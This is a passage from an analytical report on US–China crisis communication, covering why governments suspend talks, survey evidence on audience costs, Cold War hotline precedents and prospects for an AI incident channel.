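It is harder to say whether the threat worked. The hold was already four months old when Kyodo reported the warning, so the warning at most prolonged it. The administration says it needs the weapons for the war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), also blames limited missile production. That would explain slow deliveries better than a missing notice, since Washington can notify Congress of a sale years before it delivers anything. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026)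 thought Washington might hold off because the two leaders were due to meet twice more that year. With more meetings scheduled, Beijing can keep threatening to cancel one without having to do so.

The German Marshall Fund warns that China sees the hold on arms sales as proof that it has a say in their timing, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. If so, the quiet of 2026 has increased the later risk to the channels that the summits created. According to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the September meeting extended the trade truce to 2027 and launched the AI talks. So Beijing was ready, or said it was, to let a matter unrelated to AI stop the meeting at which the two governments agreed on an AI channel.

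The American side has made such threats too. In October 2025, angry at new Chinese controls on rare earth exports, Trump wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea that month. The two met there on 30 October. This is a better example of a president backing away from a threat than September 2026 is, because the conduct that prompted the threat had already happened.

Channels can also resume as quietly as threats lapse. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions cooperation on repatriating illegal immigrants. China suspended that cooperation in 2022, and neither government publicly restored it at Woodside. Lists based on announcements, like the one above, will miss some resumptions as well as some suspensions.

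### What studies of trade retaliation add

No comparable statistical study covers suspended talks, but economists have examined whether China punishes governments through trade. *Paying a Visit*, by Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann (2013), tests whether countries export less to China after their leaders receive the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom Beijing regards as a separatist. It estimates the exports of 159 countries to China from 1991 to 2008 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. The paper treats exports below the predicted level after such a meeting as a sign of punishment.

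Leaders may choose to meet the Dalai Lama when they have little trade with China to lose. To account for this, Fuchs and Klann predicted meetings from the number of Tibet support groups in a country and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern, assuming that neither affects trade in any other way. They found that meetings with heads of state or government reduced exports to China, by 8.1 per cent in the most widely reported estimate. The effect appeared only under Hu Jintao, who came to power in 2002. It fell mainly on machinery and transport equipment and disappeared in the second year after a meeting.

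Later work suggests that the effect is briefer and depends more on who is buying. Du and colleagues (2017), in *Bilateral trade and shocks in political relations*, used monthly figures for China and some of its major partners and found that the damage from political quarrels faded within months. Christina Davis, Andreas Fuchs and Kristina Johnson (2019), in *State Control and the Effects of Foreign Relations on Bilateral Trade*, found that political relations affected the imports of state-owned companies more than those of private ones. One would expect this if the government was giving the orders, since it can direct a state company far more easily than a private importer.

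The results resemble the record of suspended talks in that punishment varies with the period and the leadership, as it did among the arms packages, and usually wears off. But when a government cuts trade, its own importers lose money, and some will find ways around the order. A foreign ministry can cancel a meeting in an afternoon with almost no immediate loss, and nobody in China can defy the order by attending. Beijing will therefore probably stop talks more readily than trade, and keep them stopped for longer.

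Norway's experience fits that expectation. After the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo, Beijing froze political contacts with the Norwegian government for six years. Ministers did not meet during that time, but trade continued. Ivar Kolstad's *Too Big to Fault?* (2020) compared Norway's exports to China with those of a weighted mix of similar countries, and estimated that Norway lost about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion in sales from 2011 to 2013.

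China suspended talks with the Norwegian government for six years, but since 1989 it has never suspended talks with the whole American government for even one year. Norway is a small country and could do little to China in return. The United States can respond to a suspension with export controls or tariffs, and it has things that Beijing wants from talks.

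## Theory and survey experiments on why governments break off talks

A foreign ministry can easily call off a meeting, and theories of international politics suggest four reasons it might want to, even when both governments need the talks. A halt may signal how seriously a government takes a dispute, penalize the other side for its conduct, take the place of force, or protect leaders from criticism at home.

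### What a government gains by walking out

Any government can say that it is furious, so its rivals look for actions that a less determined government would avoid. James Fearon, an American political scientist, described two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article. A government can sink costs by giving up something it will not get back, or tie its hands by making it painful to retreat later. Suspending talks does a little of both, because the lost meetings are a sunk cost and a public demand makes it harder to return without a concession.

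Most of Beijing's suspensions look like weak signals of resolve, though. It gave up the cyber working group in 2014 and the arms control consultations in 2024, both of which Washington probably wanted more than Beijing did. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) describes a riskier signal, letting citizens protest against a foreign country. Such protests are dangerous for an authoritarian government and damaging to repress, so foreigners learn much more from whether it allows them than from a cancelled round of policy talks.

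Foreign observers notice Chinese anger, but it doesn't always make them more accommodating. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, the political scientist Andrew Chubb gave foreign policy experts a hypothetical crisis with China. While the crisis was private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After the scenario introduced Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian analysts were more likely than those from six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But the publicity did more to increase experts' support for a military response, and for standing firm under economic punishment, than to make them cautious.

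Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that public anger can still help a government coerce others if the state visibly manages it, because the target must believe that the pressure will stop if it complies. He finds that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal in the 2012 crisis, though the United States is much harder to deter.

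A government that suspends talks to win a concession has to offer the same kind of assurance. Issue linkage works only if the other side wants the talks back, knows what to offer, and expects the offer to be enough. Beijing's demand after Nancy Pelosi's visit was too vague to meet either of the last two conditions. Tara Maller, who has studied American diplomatic sanctions, argues that a government that cuts contact to apply pressure loses information about its opponent and a way to explain its own demands. China seems to have felt this loss, since it kept up informal contact after the 2014 and 2022 suspensions.

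Halting talks can also take the place of force. Ketian Zhang, a scholar of Chinese coercion, argues that Beijing coerces other states when it strongly needs to look resolute and the economic cost is low, and that it prefers non-military means when force would provoke a geopolitical backlash. Suspending a dialogue fits this description well, since it disrupts no trade and involves no force. But China does not consistently substitute one for the other. In August 2022 it fired missiles and suspended talks in the same week. After the arms package of December 2025 it held large exercises and seems to have suspended no talks.

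In Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs, citizens may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats, because retreating makes the leader look weak or incompetent. Fearon thought that democracies could generate these costs more easily, because voters can remove their leaders. Later scholars replied that party elites can also remove leaders in some authoritarian states, and that governments that hold no elections still fear mass anger. Audience costs help explain both why talks stop and why they stay suspended, because a government that has publicly set a condition must either have it met or be seen to drop it.

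### A condition for suspending a channel

One inequality can hold all these motives. A government suspends a channel when

S + pC > V + R

S is the value of the signal, abroad and at home. The chance that the halt wins a concession is p, and C is the value of that concession. V is the value the suspending government itself will lose by missing the talks. R is the burden of reopening them, including the embarrassment of returning with nothing.

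The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every column p is 0.2, C is 10 and R is 1.

| | AI dialogue | Incident channel, quiet period | Incident channel, emergency threatening both sides | Incident channel, emergency threatening only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| pC | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S + pC | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| V | 3 | 3 | 60 | 1 |
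| V + R | 4 | 4 | 61 | 2 |
| Decision | Suspend | Keep | Keep | Suspend |

The dialogue has a high S because the public has heard of it. In a quiet period few people would notice if the incident channel closed, so S is only 1. V in that column is based on a one-in-twenty chance of an emergency during the halt and a value of 60 for the line in that emergency.

Solving the inequality for p shows that suspending is worthwhile when the chance of a concession exceeds (V + R − S) / C. This threshold is below zero for the dialogue, so the government would suspend it even with no chance of a concession. For the quiet incident channel the threshold is 0.3, not far above the assumed chance of 0.2. If Washington shows how badly it wants the channel, Beijing may raise its estimate of p and decide that suspending it is worthwhile. In an emergency that threatens both sides, even a certain concession would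 not make suspending worthwhile.

The last column is the most worrying. A government that faces no danger and already knows what happened loses very little by ignoring a call. China was roughly in that position when it declined the American call about the balloon. In the first hours of an AI emergency, however, a government might not know whether it was in danger. With these numbers, even a one-in-ten chance that the emergency threatened both sides would be enough to make it answer, because V would rise to 6.9 and V + R to 7.9, which is more than 7.

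The inequality also explains why governments often leave their conditions vague. A precise demand raises p, because the other side knows what to concede, but it also raises R, because everyone can see if the government returns to talks without getting what it demanded. Beijing's vague conditions in 2014 and 2022 suggest that it cared more about keeping R low than about winning a particular concession. Its reported threat over arms sales in September 2026 was precise but private, which made it easier to drop.

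Unlike a real government, the model's government decides as a single person with a list of values. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official for Asia, blames China's collective decision-making for how rarely hotlines have helped in a crisis. An officer who needs several leaders' permission to speak can't act on a high V, however obvious. The model therefore probably understates the risk that a call will go unanswered in the first hours.

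### What Chinese citizens punish

The size of R depends partly on whether Chinese citizens mind when their government retreats. Survey experiments can test this. Researchers describe the same crisis to randomly chosen groups, change one detail between groups, and compare the answers.

Li and Chen (2018) ran a series of survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Respondents substantially disapproved of the government when it made empty threats or broke commitments, and their main worry was damage to China's international reputation. This fits Fearon's theory, even though China has no competitive elections.

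Governments can avoid much of that disapproval by choosing their words carefully. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments in China, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. In *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea*, Weiss reported that Chinese internet users also liked tough talk even when no tough action followed.

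This suggests that Beijing can suspend talks with angry but vague language and lose little public approval when it later returns. It would lose more if it had promised, say, not to resume AI talks until Washington lifted export controls. However, the experiments tested threats of force, and citizens may care less when a government breaks a promise about meetings.

Official anger can also create new pressure. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, ran two survey experiments in China and a quasi-experiment, which used real American naval patrols in the South China Sea instead of random assignment. When people saw an incident as a provocation, they were more likely to disapprove of a government that failed to respond firmly. This held whether the provocation was hypothetical, remembered, exaggerated or real.

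This seems to conflict with Weiss's earlier finding that reminders of China's "national humiliation" by foreign powers between the 1840s and 1940s made internet users more likely to approve of current foreign policy. The two findings can both be true if grievances help a government until it has to act on them. A foreign ministry that immediately calls an AI accident an American provocation may therefore find it harder to take an American call the next day.

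Governments can suspend talks to satisfy a public that expects action, and there is direct evidence that Chinese citizens accept this. A March 2013 survey asked more than 1,400 people in five Chinese cities how the government should handle its maritime disputes. *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that solid majorities backed cancelling official visits and reducing cooperative projects. Only 41 per cent thought sending troops should be an option in a crisis over the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, which Japan controls and China claims. More than 57 per cent also supported seeking a compromise through negotiation, and more than 61 per cent supported submitting the disputes to UN arbitration. Many respondents must have approved of both breaking off contact and negotiating, so resuming talks would not necessarily have disappointed them.

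The most useful experiment on ending a quarrel is Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, which used a survey carried out in China in 2015. It took approval of a leader who simply made concessions as its baseline and then tested five ways of making them:

| How the leader backs down | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Pledges economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
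| Appeals to China's "peaceful identity" | Higher |
| Cites the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepts UN mediation | Higher |
| Yields to US military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

According to Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high*, appealing to a peaceful identity made backing down less politically damaging, even in a crisis with Japan over the Diaoyu islands. Chinese leaders who want to reopen an AI channel should therefore be able to find an acceptable explanation, such as the danger AI poses to China's own development.

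Washington could make that harder by trying to force the channel open. The 2015 cyber agreement followed a threat of sanctions, but it isn't a clear counterexample. The threat was economic, and the final text bound both countries equally, so Chinese leaders could present the result as a success. A public ultimatum backed by warships would be closer to what Quek and Johnston tested.

Most of these surveys date from around 2013 to 2015, and opinion has since shifted. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* reports a later poll in which 62 per cent of respondents backed retaliation in the trade war, such as cutting off rare-earth exports, even if it hurt China. Only 4 per cent supported negotiating over American export controls on chips. Views of the United States had been more evenly divided in 2024. Beijing might now find it easier to suspend AI talks over chip controls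 than the older experiments imply, and somewhat harder to resume them unless the controls are eased.

Respondents may also hide what they think. According to China Leadership Monitor, people who answer online surveys in China do not know who the researchers are or whether the government can see their answers. Random assignment helps, because if everyone overstates their approval by the same amount, the difference between groups is still correct. But if the people who hide their views are those who dislike a policy, the experiments will understate audience costs.

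### American opinion after a clash with China

American opinion matters as well, because Washington postponed a visit it had wanted when the balloon appeared in 2023. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested how Americans respond to an incident. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and described a dispute over American military operations in the East China Sea. A control group read only this background. Four other groups also read about an incident: a Chinese attack that killed an American pilot, a fatal collision after a Chinese plane had made dangerous passes, the same passes without a collision, or a pilot's death in a storm.

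| Comparison | Would use force to assert the US claim | Would accept some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, compared with no incident | 64%, up from 40% | 66%, up from 57% |
| Collision, compared with near miss | 58%, up from 46% | 66%, up from 58% |
| Storm crash, compared with no incident | No detectable change | No detectable change |

By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the attack raised support for force by 17 to 31 percentage points, and the collision raised it by 5 to 19. The attack also made more people willing to accept military deaths (38 per cent, up from 27) and at least a low risk of war (58 per cent, up from 42). After the collision, the changes on those two questions were too small to distinguish from chance.

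The collision is the most revealing case because only luck separated it from the near miss. China had behaved equally dangerously in both, and respondents judged its intentions and military strength to be about the same, so learning something new about China does not explain their tougher stance. The two fatal clashes made them care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Even so, avoiding a deadly conflict was the highest-rated reason overall.

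These results extend Fearon's theory, in which leaders create audience costs by making threats. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that a foreign act can create them too, because citizens may punish a leader for backing down after an incident even if the leader never promised to respond. They also mention that a pilot study in China gave similar results.

They argue that an apology can lower the pressure, and their examples include the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 plane collision. But the Chinese military stayed away from talks for months after President Clinton apologised for the bombing. An apology may stop a crisis from getting worse without being enough to restore a channel.

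### Do crisis lines prevent accidents or encourage risks?

American officials often describe crisis lines as guardrails. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, observed that these officials seemed eager for diplomacy with China on only a few subjects, including crisis management and arms control. Before becoming Joe Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, Kurt Campbell wrote with Ali Wyne that there were "few guardrails in place to prevent misunderstandings or miscalculations from escalating". The International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, also warns that unintended collisions have become more likely as both militaries become more active in the South China Sea.

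This argument assumes that neither side wants a crisis. In *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, Stokes and Cooper (2020) explain what may happen if one side does, using the American strategist Thomas Schelling's description of brinkmanship as a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two warships manoeuvre close together, they may collide and start a fight that neither government ordered, and fear of this keeps them apart. A dependable crisis line makes such a fight less likely, so a government that gains from close manoeuvring can take the risk of going closer.

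The suspicion of hotlines that Fortune attributed to Chinese leaders is a version of this argument. In their view, American reconnaissance flights are dangerous because they come so close to China's coast, and a hotline that makes the flights safer also makes them easier to continue. Stokes and Cooper apply the same reasoning to China's behavior, arguing that Beijing might take more risks in the "gray zone" (hostile acts short of open conflict) if it felt sure that American forces would not escalate.

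Not all Chinese specialists distrust crisis management. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* discusses translated work by Zhang Tuosheng of Peking University, including a paper whose title calls stronger crisis management the "top priority" in China's security relations with the United States and Japan.

China's behaviour gives some support to both views. If Beijing believed that crisis lines mainly helped Washington, it would have had little reason to agree to the defence line in 2008. Stokes and Cooper think China wanted arrangements specifically for a conventional clash with the US military, because it doubted it could control the escalation. They think it felt more confident with weaker neighbours and preferred to keep its freedom of action. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has repeatedly avoided using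 its hotline with the Philippines, even when a call might have reduced the risk. Yet China agreed to a line between its Southern Theater Command and Vietnam's navy. Vietnam is also much weaker than China, so relative strength can't be the whole explanation.

Agreeing to a hotline commits Beijing to very little, because it can still decline to answer. Foreign Affairs' *Why China Won't Talk* (2023) argues that Beijing believes answering would signal weakness and a willingness to de-escalate, which would defeat the purpose of brinkmanship. The March 2009 confrontation between Chinese vessels and the surveillance ship *Impeccable* fits this reading. Mastro's *Signaling and Military Provocation in Chinese National Security Strategy* interprets it as a deliberate attempt, backed by a coordinated media campaign, to make the United States stop its surveillance. If she is right, the Chinese officials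 who let the phone ring had no misunderstanding to clear up, and a reassuring conversation would have reduced the pressure that the vessels had been sent to create.

There is less evidence that the line made anyone reckless. Stokes and Cooper cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who counted only four uses of it by the two militaries between 2008 and 2014, so American commanders are unlikely to have relied on it to get them out of trouble. The PLA used the line to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea, so Chinese officers apparently found it useful for making complaints.

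The same article repeats a claim by John Garnaut, an Australian analyst, that China twice cut off the defence line for long periods in protest at American actions. It gives no dates and does not identify the actions. If the claim is correct, these cutoffs are the closest precedent for freezing an AI incident channel, because they affected the line itself rather than a meeting or a single call.

The guardrail view is strongest for accidents that both governments fear, such as an AI model spreading through both countries' networks. Schelling's logic applies better when a government deliberately creates a danger and relies on the incident channel to contain it. For example, a government might be more willing to use an AI agent for hacking if it knew it could call the other side to explain after the agent spread to a hospital. Beijing or Washington could then reasonably worry that the channel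 was protecting the other side's operations.

### From a mid-air collision to an AI accident

Two scenarios in the American experiment roughly resemble possible AI incidents. A system that failed during ordinary commercial use would be like the storm, which did not harden opinion. A system that got out of control during a cyber operation would be like the collision, in which deliberate risky behaviour caused accidental harm. Many AI accidents would fall between the two. If a Chinese laboratory's model damaged American hospitals, for example, the laboratory would at least have been careless, whereas China had no part in the storm. The experiment did not test how people respond to carelessness.

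The researchers also told respondents exactly what had happened. After a real AI incident, the public might wait weeks for a reliable attribution and hear several contradictory ones first. If a government called the event an attack during that time, it could produce the stronger reaction even if investigators later found that it was an accident.

The kind of harm also matters. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of historical cases that deaths are central to provocation. An AI system that stole data or disrupted payments might anger people less than a pilot's death would, but one that shut down a hospital could anger them more. The main questions in the experiment concerned force, economic costs, deaths and the risk of war, so the answers do not show how many Americans would want their government to stop talking. Some people who wanted a tougher policy might also have wanted talks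 to continue.

People probably have less settled views about AI than about disputed islands. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, asked Chinese respondents to rate statements from 1 to 7. On average, they gave 5.49 to the principle that machines must never decide over life and death without human control, and 4.98 for how appropriate a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention would be. These positions are hard to reconcile, yet both scored above the midpoint of 4. If opinions are this flexible, Chinese leaders would have more freedom to describe an AI incident as a shared accident than they have over Taiwan.

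Asking the public to see the other side's point of view might not help much. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, summarised by the University of Hong Kong, found that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. An American official who publicly explained why a Chinese laboratory had been slow to report an accident might make voters angrier. Officials could give the same explanation privately over an incident channel without that risk, if the channel were still open.

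## Comparative evidence: crisis lines that kept working, and proposals drawn from them

Washington and Moscow kept several channels open through decades of crises, including a text link between their leaders, a yearly meeting of naval officers, and a pair of offices that exchange notices about missiles. They were at least as hostile to each other as Washington and Beijing are now, so hostility alone does not close a channel. But they let other arrangements collapse, most recently the inspections under their last nuclear treaty.

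### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

The Washington–Moscow hotline used teleprinters, although it is popularly known as the red telephone. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders time to think and left a written record. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio route through Tangier. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, day and night. The American messages included passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov.

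The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American aircraft heading for the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria.

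The hotline was less useful when one side lied. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was false. Carter then embargoed grain sales, asked the Senate to delay an arms control treaty and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Neither leader closed the hotline. Doing so would have reduced his own country's protection against an accidental nuclear war, and a grain embargo was a much less risky way to show anger.

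### Naval officers who met every year

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other so closely that some collided, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

The agreement bans specific acts, such as aiming guns or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shining searchlights at their bridges. It also specifies the signals captains should use to show their intentions. Naval attachés pass on complaints during the year, and delegations from both navies review them at an annual meeting. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice.

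In October 1973, another Arab–Israeli war brought well over a hundred American and Soviet warships into the Mediterranean, and Washington put its forces on alert worldwide. The ships followed each other at close range without a serious collision. The annual meeting also went ahead in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

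Political incidents sometimes disrupted the meetings. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission in East Germany. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, cut the social events from that year's naval meeting in protest, and Moscow postponed its delegation's visit. The agreement stayed in force and the meetings resumed. The rules also could not stop a captain who had orders to collide. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had a right to sail through its territorial waters.

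The closest US–Chinese equivalent is the MMCA. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the annual meeting took place from 18 to 20 November 2026, after a working group met in Hawaii in May. Officers reviewed how the two militaries had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, much as American and Soviet officers used to. But China refused the MMCA meeting in 2007 and cancelled it in 2022.

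Soviet and Chinese interests probably explain the difference better than the wording of the agreements does. American and Soviet ships harassed each other across the world's oceans, so both navies had crews to protect. The Soviet navy also gained recognition as an equal from its agreement. Beijing's main complaint is that American ships and aircraft operate near China at all, and making encounters safer doesn't address that. China's interest in common rules may grow as its own navy sails further from home.

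### Two offices and a broken treaty

Warner later became a senator and, with his colleague Sam Nunn, promoted the nuclear risk reduction centres. The two governments agreed in September 1987 to create them and opened them the next year, one in the State Department and one in Moscow. Their staff do not negotiate, but work round the clock exchanging written notices in fixed formats, for example that a missile test is coming.

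Most of the later traffic came from New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It required notices about the movement and status of weapons, and allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and blamed Western support for Ukraine. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by then. Russia stopped sending them, and the United States withheld most of its own in return.

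The offices stayed open, however, and Russia said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988. It did so even on 21 November 2024, when it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Moscow had notified it shortly beforehand through the risk reduction channel, and the Kremlin said the warning came thirty minutes before the launch. Russia had a selfish reason to give warning, since American officers might otherwise have mistaken the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

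China has done something similar. On 25 September 2024, it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test in decades, and gave the United States some advance notice. Two months earlier, it had halted arms control consultations with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan. Beijing was therefore willing to warn Washington about a missile test even while it refused to hold arms control talks.

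For an AI incident channel, the closest precedent is a cyber arrangement that Presidents Obama and Putin announced in June 2013. It let each government use the risk reduction centres to ask about a cyber incident that seemed to come from the other's territory. It also created a voice line between two senior officials and a working group for wider discussion. Washington suspended the working group in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, but the link between the centres remained. On 31 October 2016, more than two years after the suspension, the Obama administration reportedly used that link to send Moscow a message about hacking that warned it not to interfere in the presidential election, and got a noncommittal answer. It is unclear whether the message changed anything in Moscow.

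### Features that survivors share

Technical staff run all of these channels, which carry routine traffic, have a narrow scope, rest on written agreements, and get little public attention. If those features protected a channel, other channels that had them should have lasted too.

| Feature | A channel that had it and lasted | A channel that had it and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Incidents at Sea meetings | MMCA meetings, cancelled in 2007 and 2022 |
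| Routine traffic | US–Soviet hotline, tested hourly | North–South Korean lines, called twice a day |
| Narrow scope | US–Russian missile launch notices | US–Chinese cooperation on repatriating migrants, suspended in 2022 |
| Legal basis | Nuclear risk reduction centres | New START, suspended by Russia in 2023 |
| Low publicity | Incidents at Sea meetings | Calls between US and Chinese theatre commanders, cancelled in 2022 |

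The Korean lines are the most discouraging of these counterexamples. Officials in the two Koreas used to call each other every morning and afternoon. North Korea cut the lines in June 2020 over leaflets that activists had sent across the border, restored them in July 2021, and cut them again within two weeks. It reconnected them that October and stopped answering in April 2023. The daily calls made each break easy to stage, because Pyongyang had only to stop answering. But they also meant that Seoul learned at once that the line was dead, whereas a government without routine calls may not find out until it has an emergency.

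A treaty protects a channel less than its formal status suggests. When Russia suspended New START, a ratified treaty, Washington called the suspension legally invalid, but the inspectors did not return. The Washington–Moscow hotline, which has lasted six decades, began with a memorandum. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India expelled Pakistan's military attachés and suspended a river-sharing treaty that had survived several wars. But the telephone line between the two armies' heads of operations stayed open, and on 10 May they used it to agree to stop firing.

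Secrecy isn't essential either. The hotline was famous from the start, which may even have helped, since a leader who closed it would have alarmed his own citizens.

The channels that survived all seem to be ones that a government could not stop using without endangering itself. A state that gives no notice of a missile test risks having it mistaken for an attack, and a navy that abandons the rules at sea puts its own crews at risk. By contrast, a government that ends inspections or migrant flights can expect the other side to bear most of the immediate harm. The MMCA fits this explanation less well, since collisions also kill Chinese pilots and sailors, as when a Chinese pilot died in 2001. Beijing may have judged that risk worth taking to discourage American patrols.

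An AI incident line could similarly appeal to the government that sends the warning. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that then attacked American networks, an early message would be Beijing's best chance to persuade Washington that it had not ordered the attack. But the receiving government would have less reason to keep the line open in a year without incidents, and a handful of cases between nuclear rivals can't prove that the same reasoning will hold for AI.

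### What private experts can do when officials stop

Track 2 talks have a long record of continuing when relations between governments are bad. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. That October, prominent private citizens from both countries still met at Dartmouth College for the first of a series of conferences that continued through the Cold War.

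US–Chinese Track 2 talks on AI also predate official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass interviews R. David Edelman about their seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on the subject. They stress the value of continuing such talks despite US–Chinese rivalry, and describe shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Those seven years include the 2022 freeze and the balloon incident, so private discussion of AI was possible when several official channels were closed. Both men took part in the dialogue, though, so they have an interest in saying it was worthwhile.

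Such talks can prepare ideas for officials and show each side what worries the other. They can also keep people acquainted, which matters because the experts who understand a failing model may work for a company rather than a government. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI risks. The first meeting took place ten months before the two governments held official AI talks in the same city.

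Even so, the participants needed their governments' tolerance. According to the same report, American, British and Chinese officials knew about the Geneva meetings. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua project, was a former vice foreign minister, and her American counterpart, John Allen, was a retired general. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A government can close Track 2 without an announcement by keeping its experts at home, as the disruption of the Sanya Initiative in 2010 suggested.

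Washington has similar control over funding. A semi-official dialogue on nuclear weapons between American and Chinese experts ran for about fifteen years and stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to Reuters. The experts did not meet again until March 2024, in Shanghai. The dialogue was therefore absent during the worst years for official talks, when it would have been most useful as a substitute.

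In an AI emergency, private experts could play the more modest role of passing on information early. An American researcher might call a colleague in Beijing and learn that a model's weights had been stolen, hours before either foreign ministry was ready to speak. But the colleague could not promise that the Chinese government would act, and might break Chinese secrecy laws by answering. An American official who heard the news second-hand would also have to decide whether Beijing had planted it.

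### The military memorandum of September 2026

The most immediate test of whether Washington and Beijing will strengthen their crisis lines is military. On 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

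The memorandum apparently remained unsigned after the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two militaries' crisis communications working group met in Washington at the start of that month and discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America, but announced no signature. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian news item based on the *South China Morning Post*, reported on 15 November that the talks were moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration. The two sides were trying to finish before Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the memorandum, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not name it when he described the results of the trip, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve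 humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents' next chance to announce it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

If the report about the American administration is right, Washington, not Beijing, is holding up the text. At a three-way summit with Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, according to Global Times. The summit's joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gives no date and does not mention crisis lines. The AI channel could face a similar delay, since American agencies could disagree just as easily over what to tell Beijing about an AI failure.

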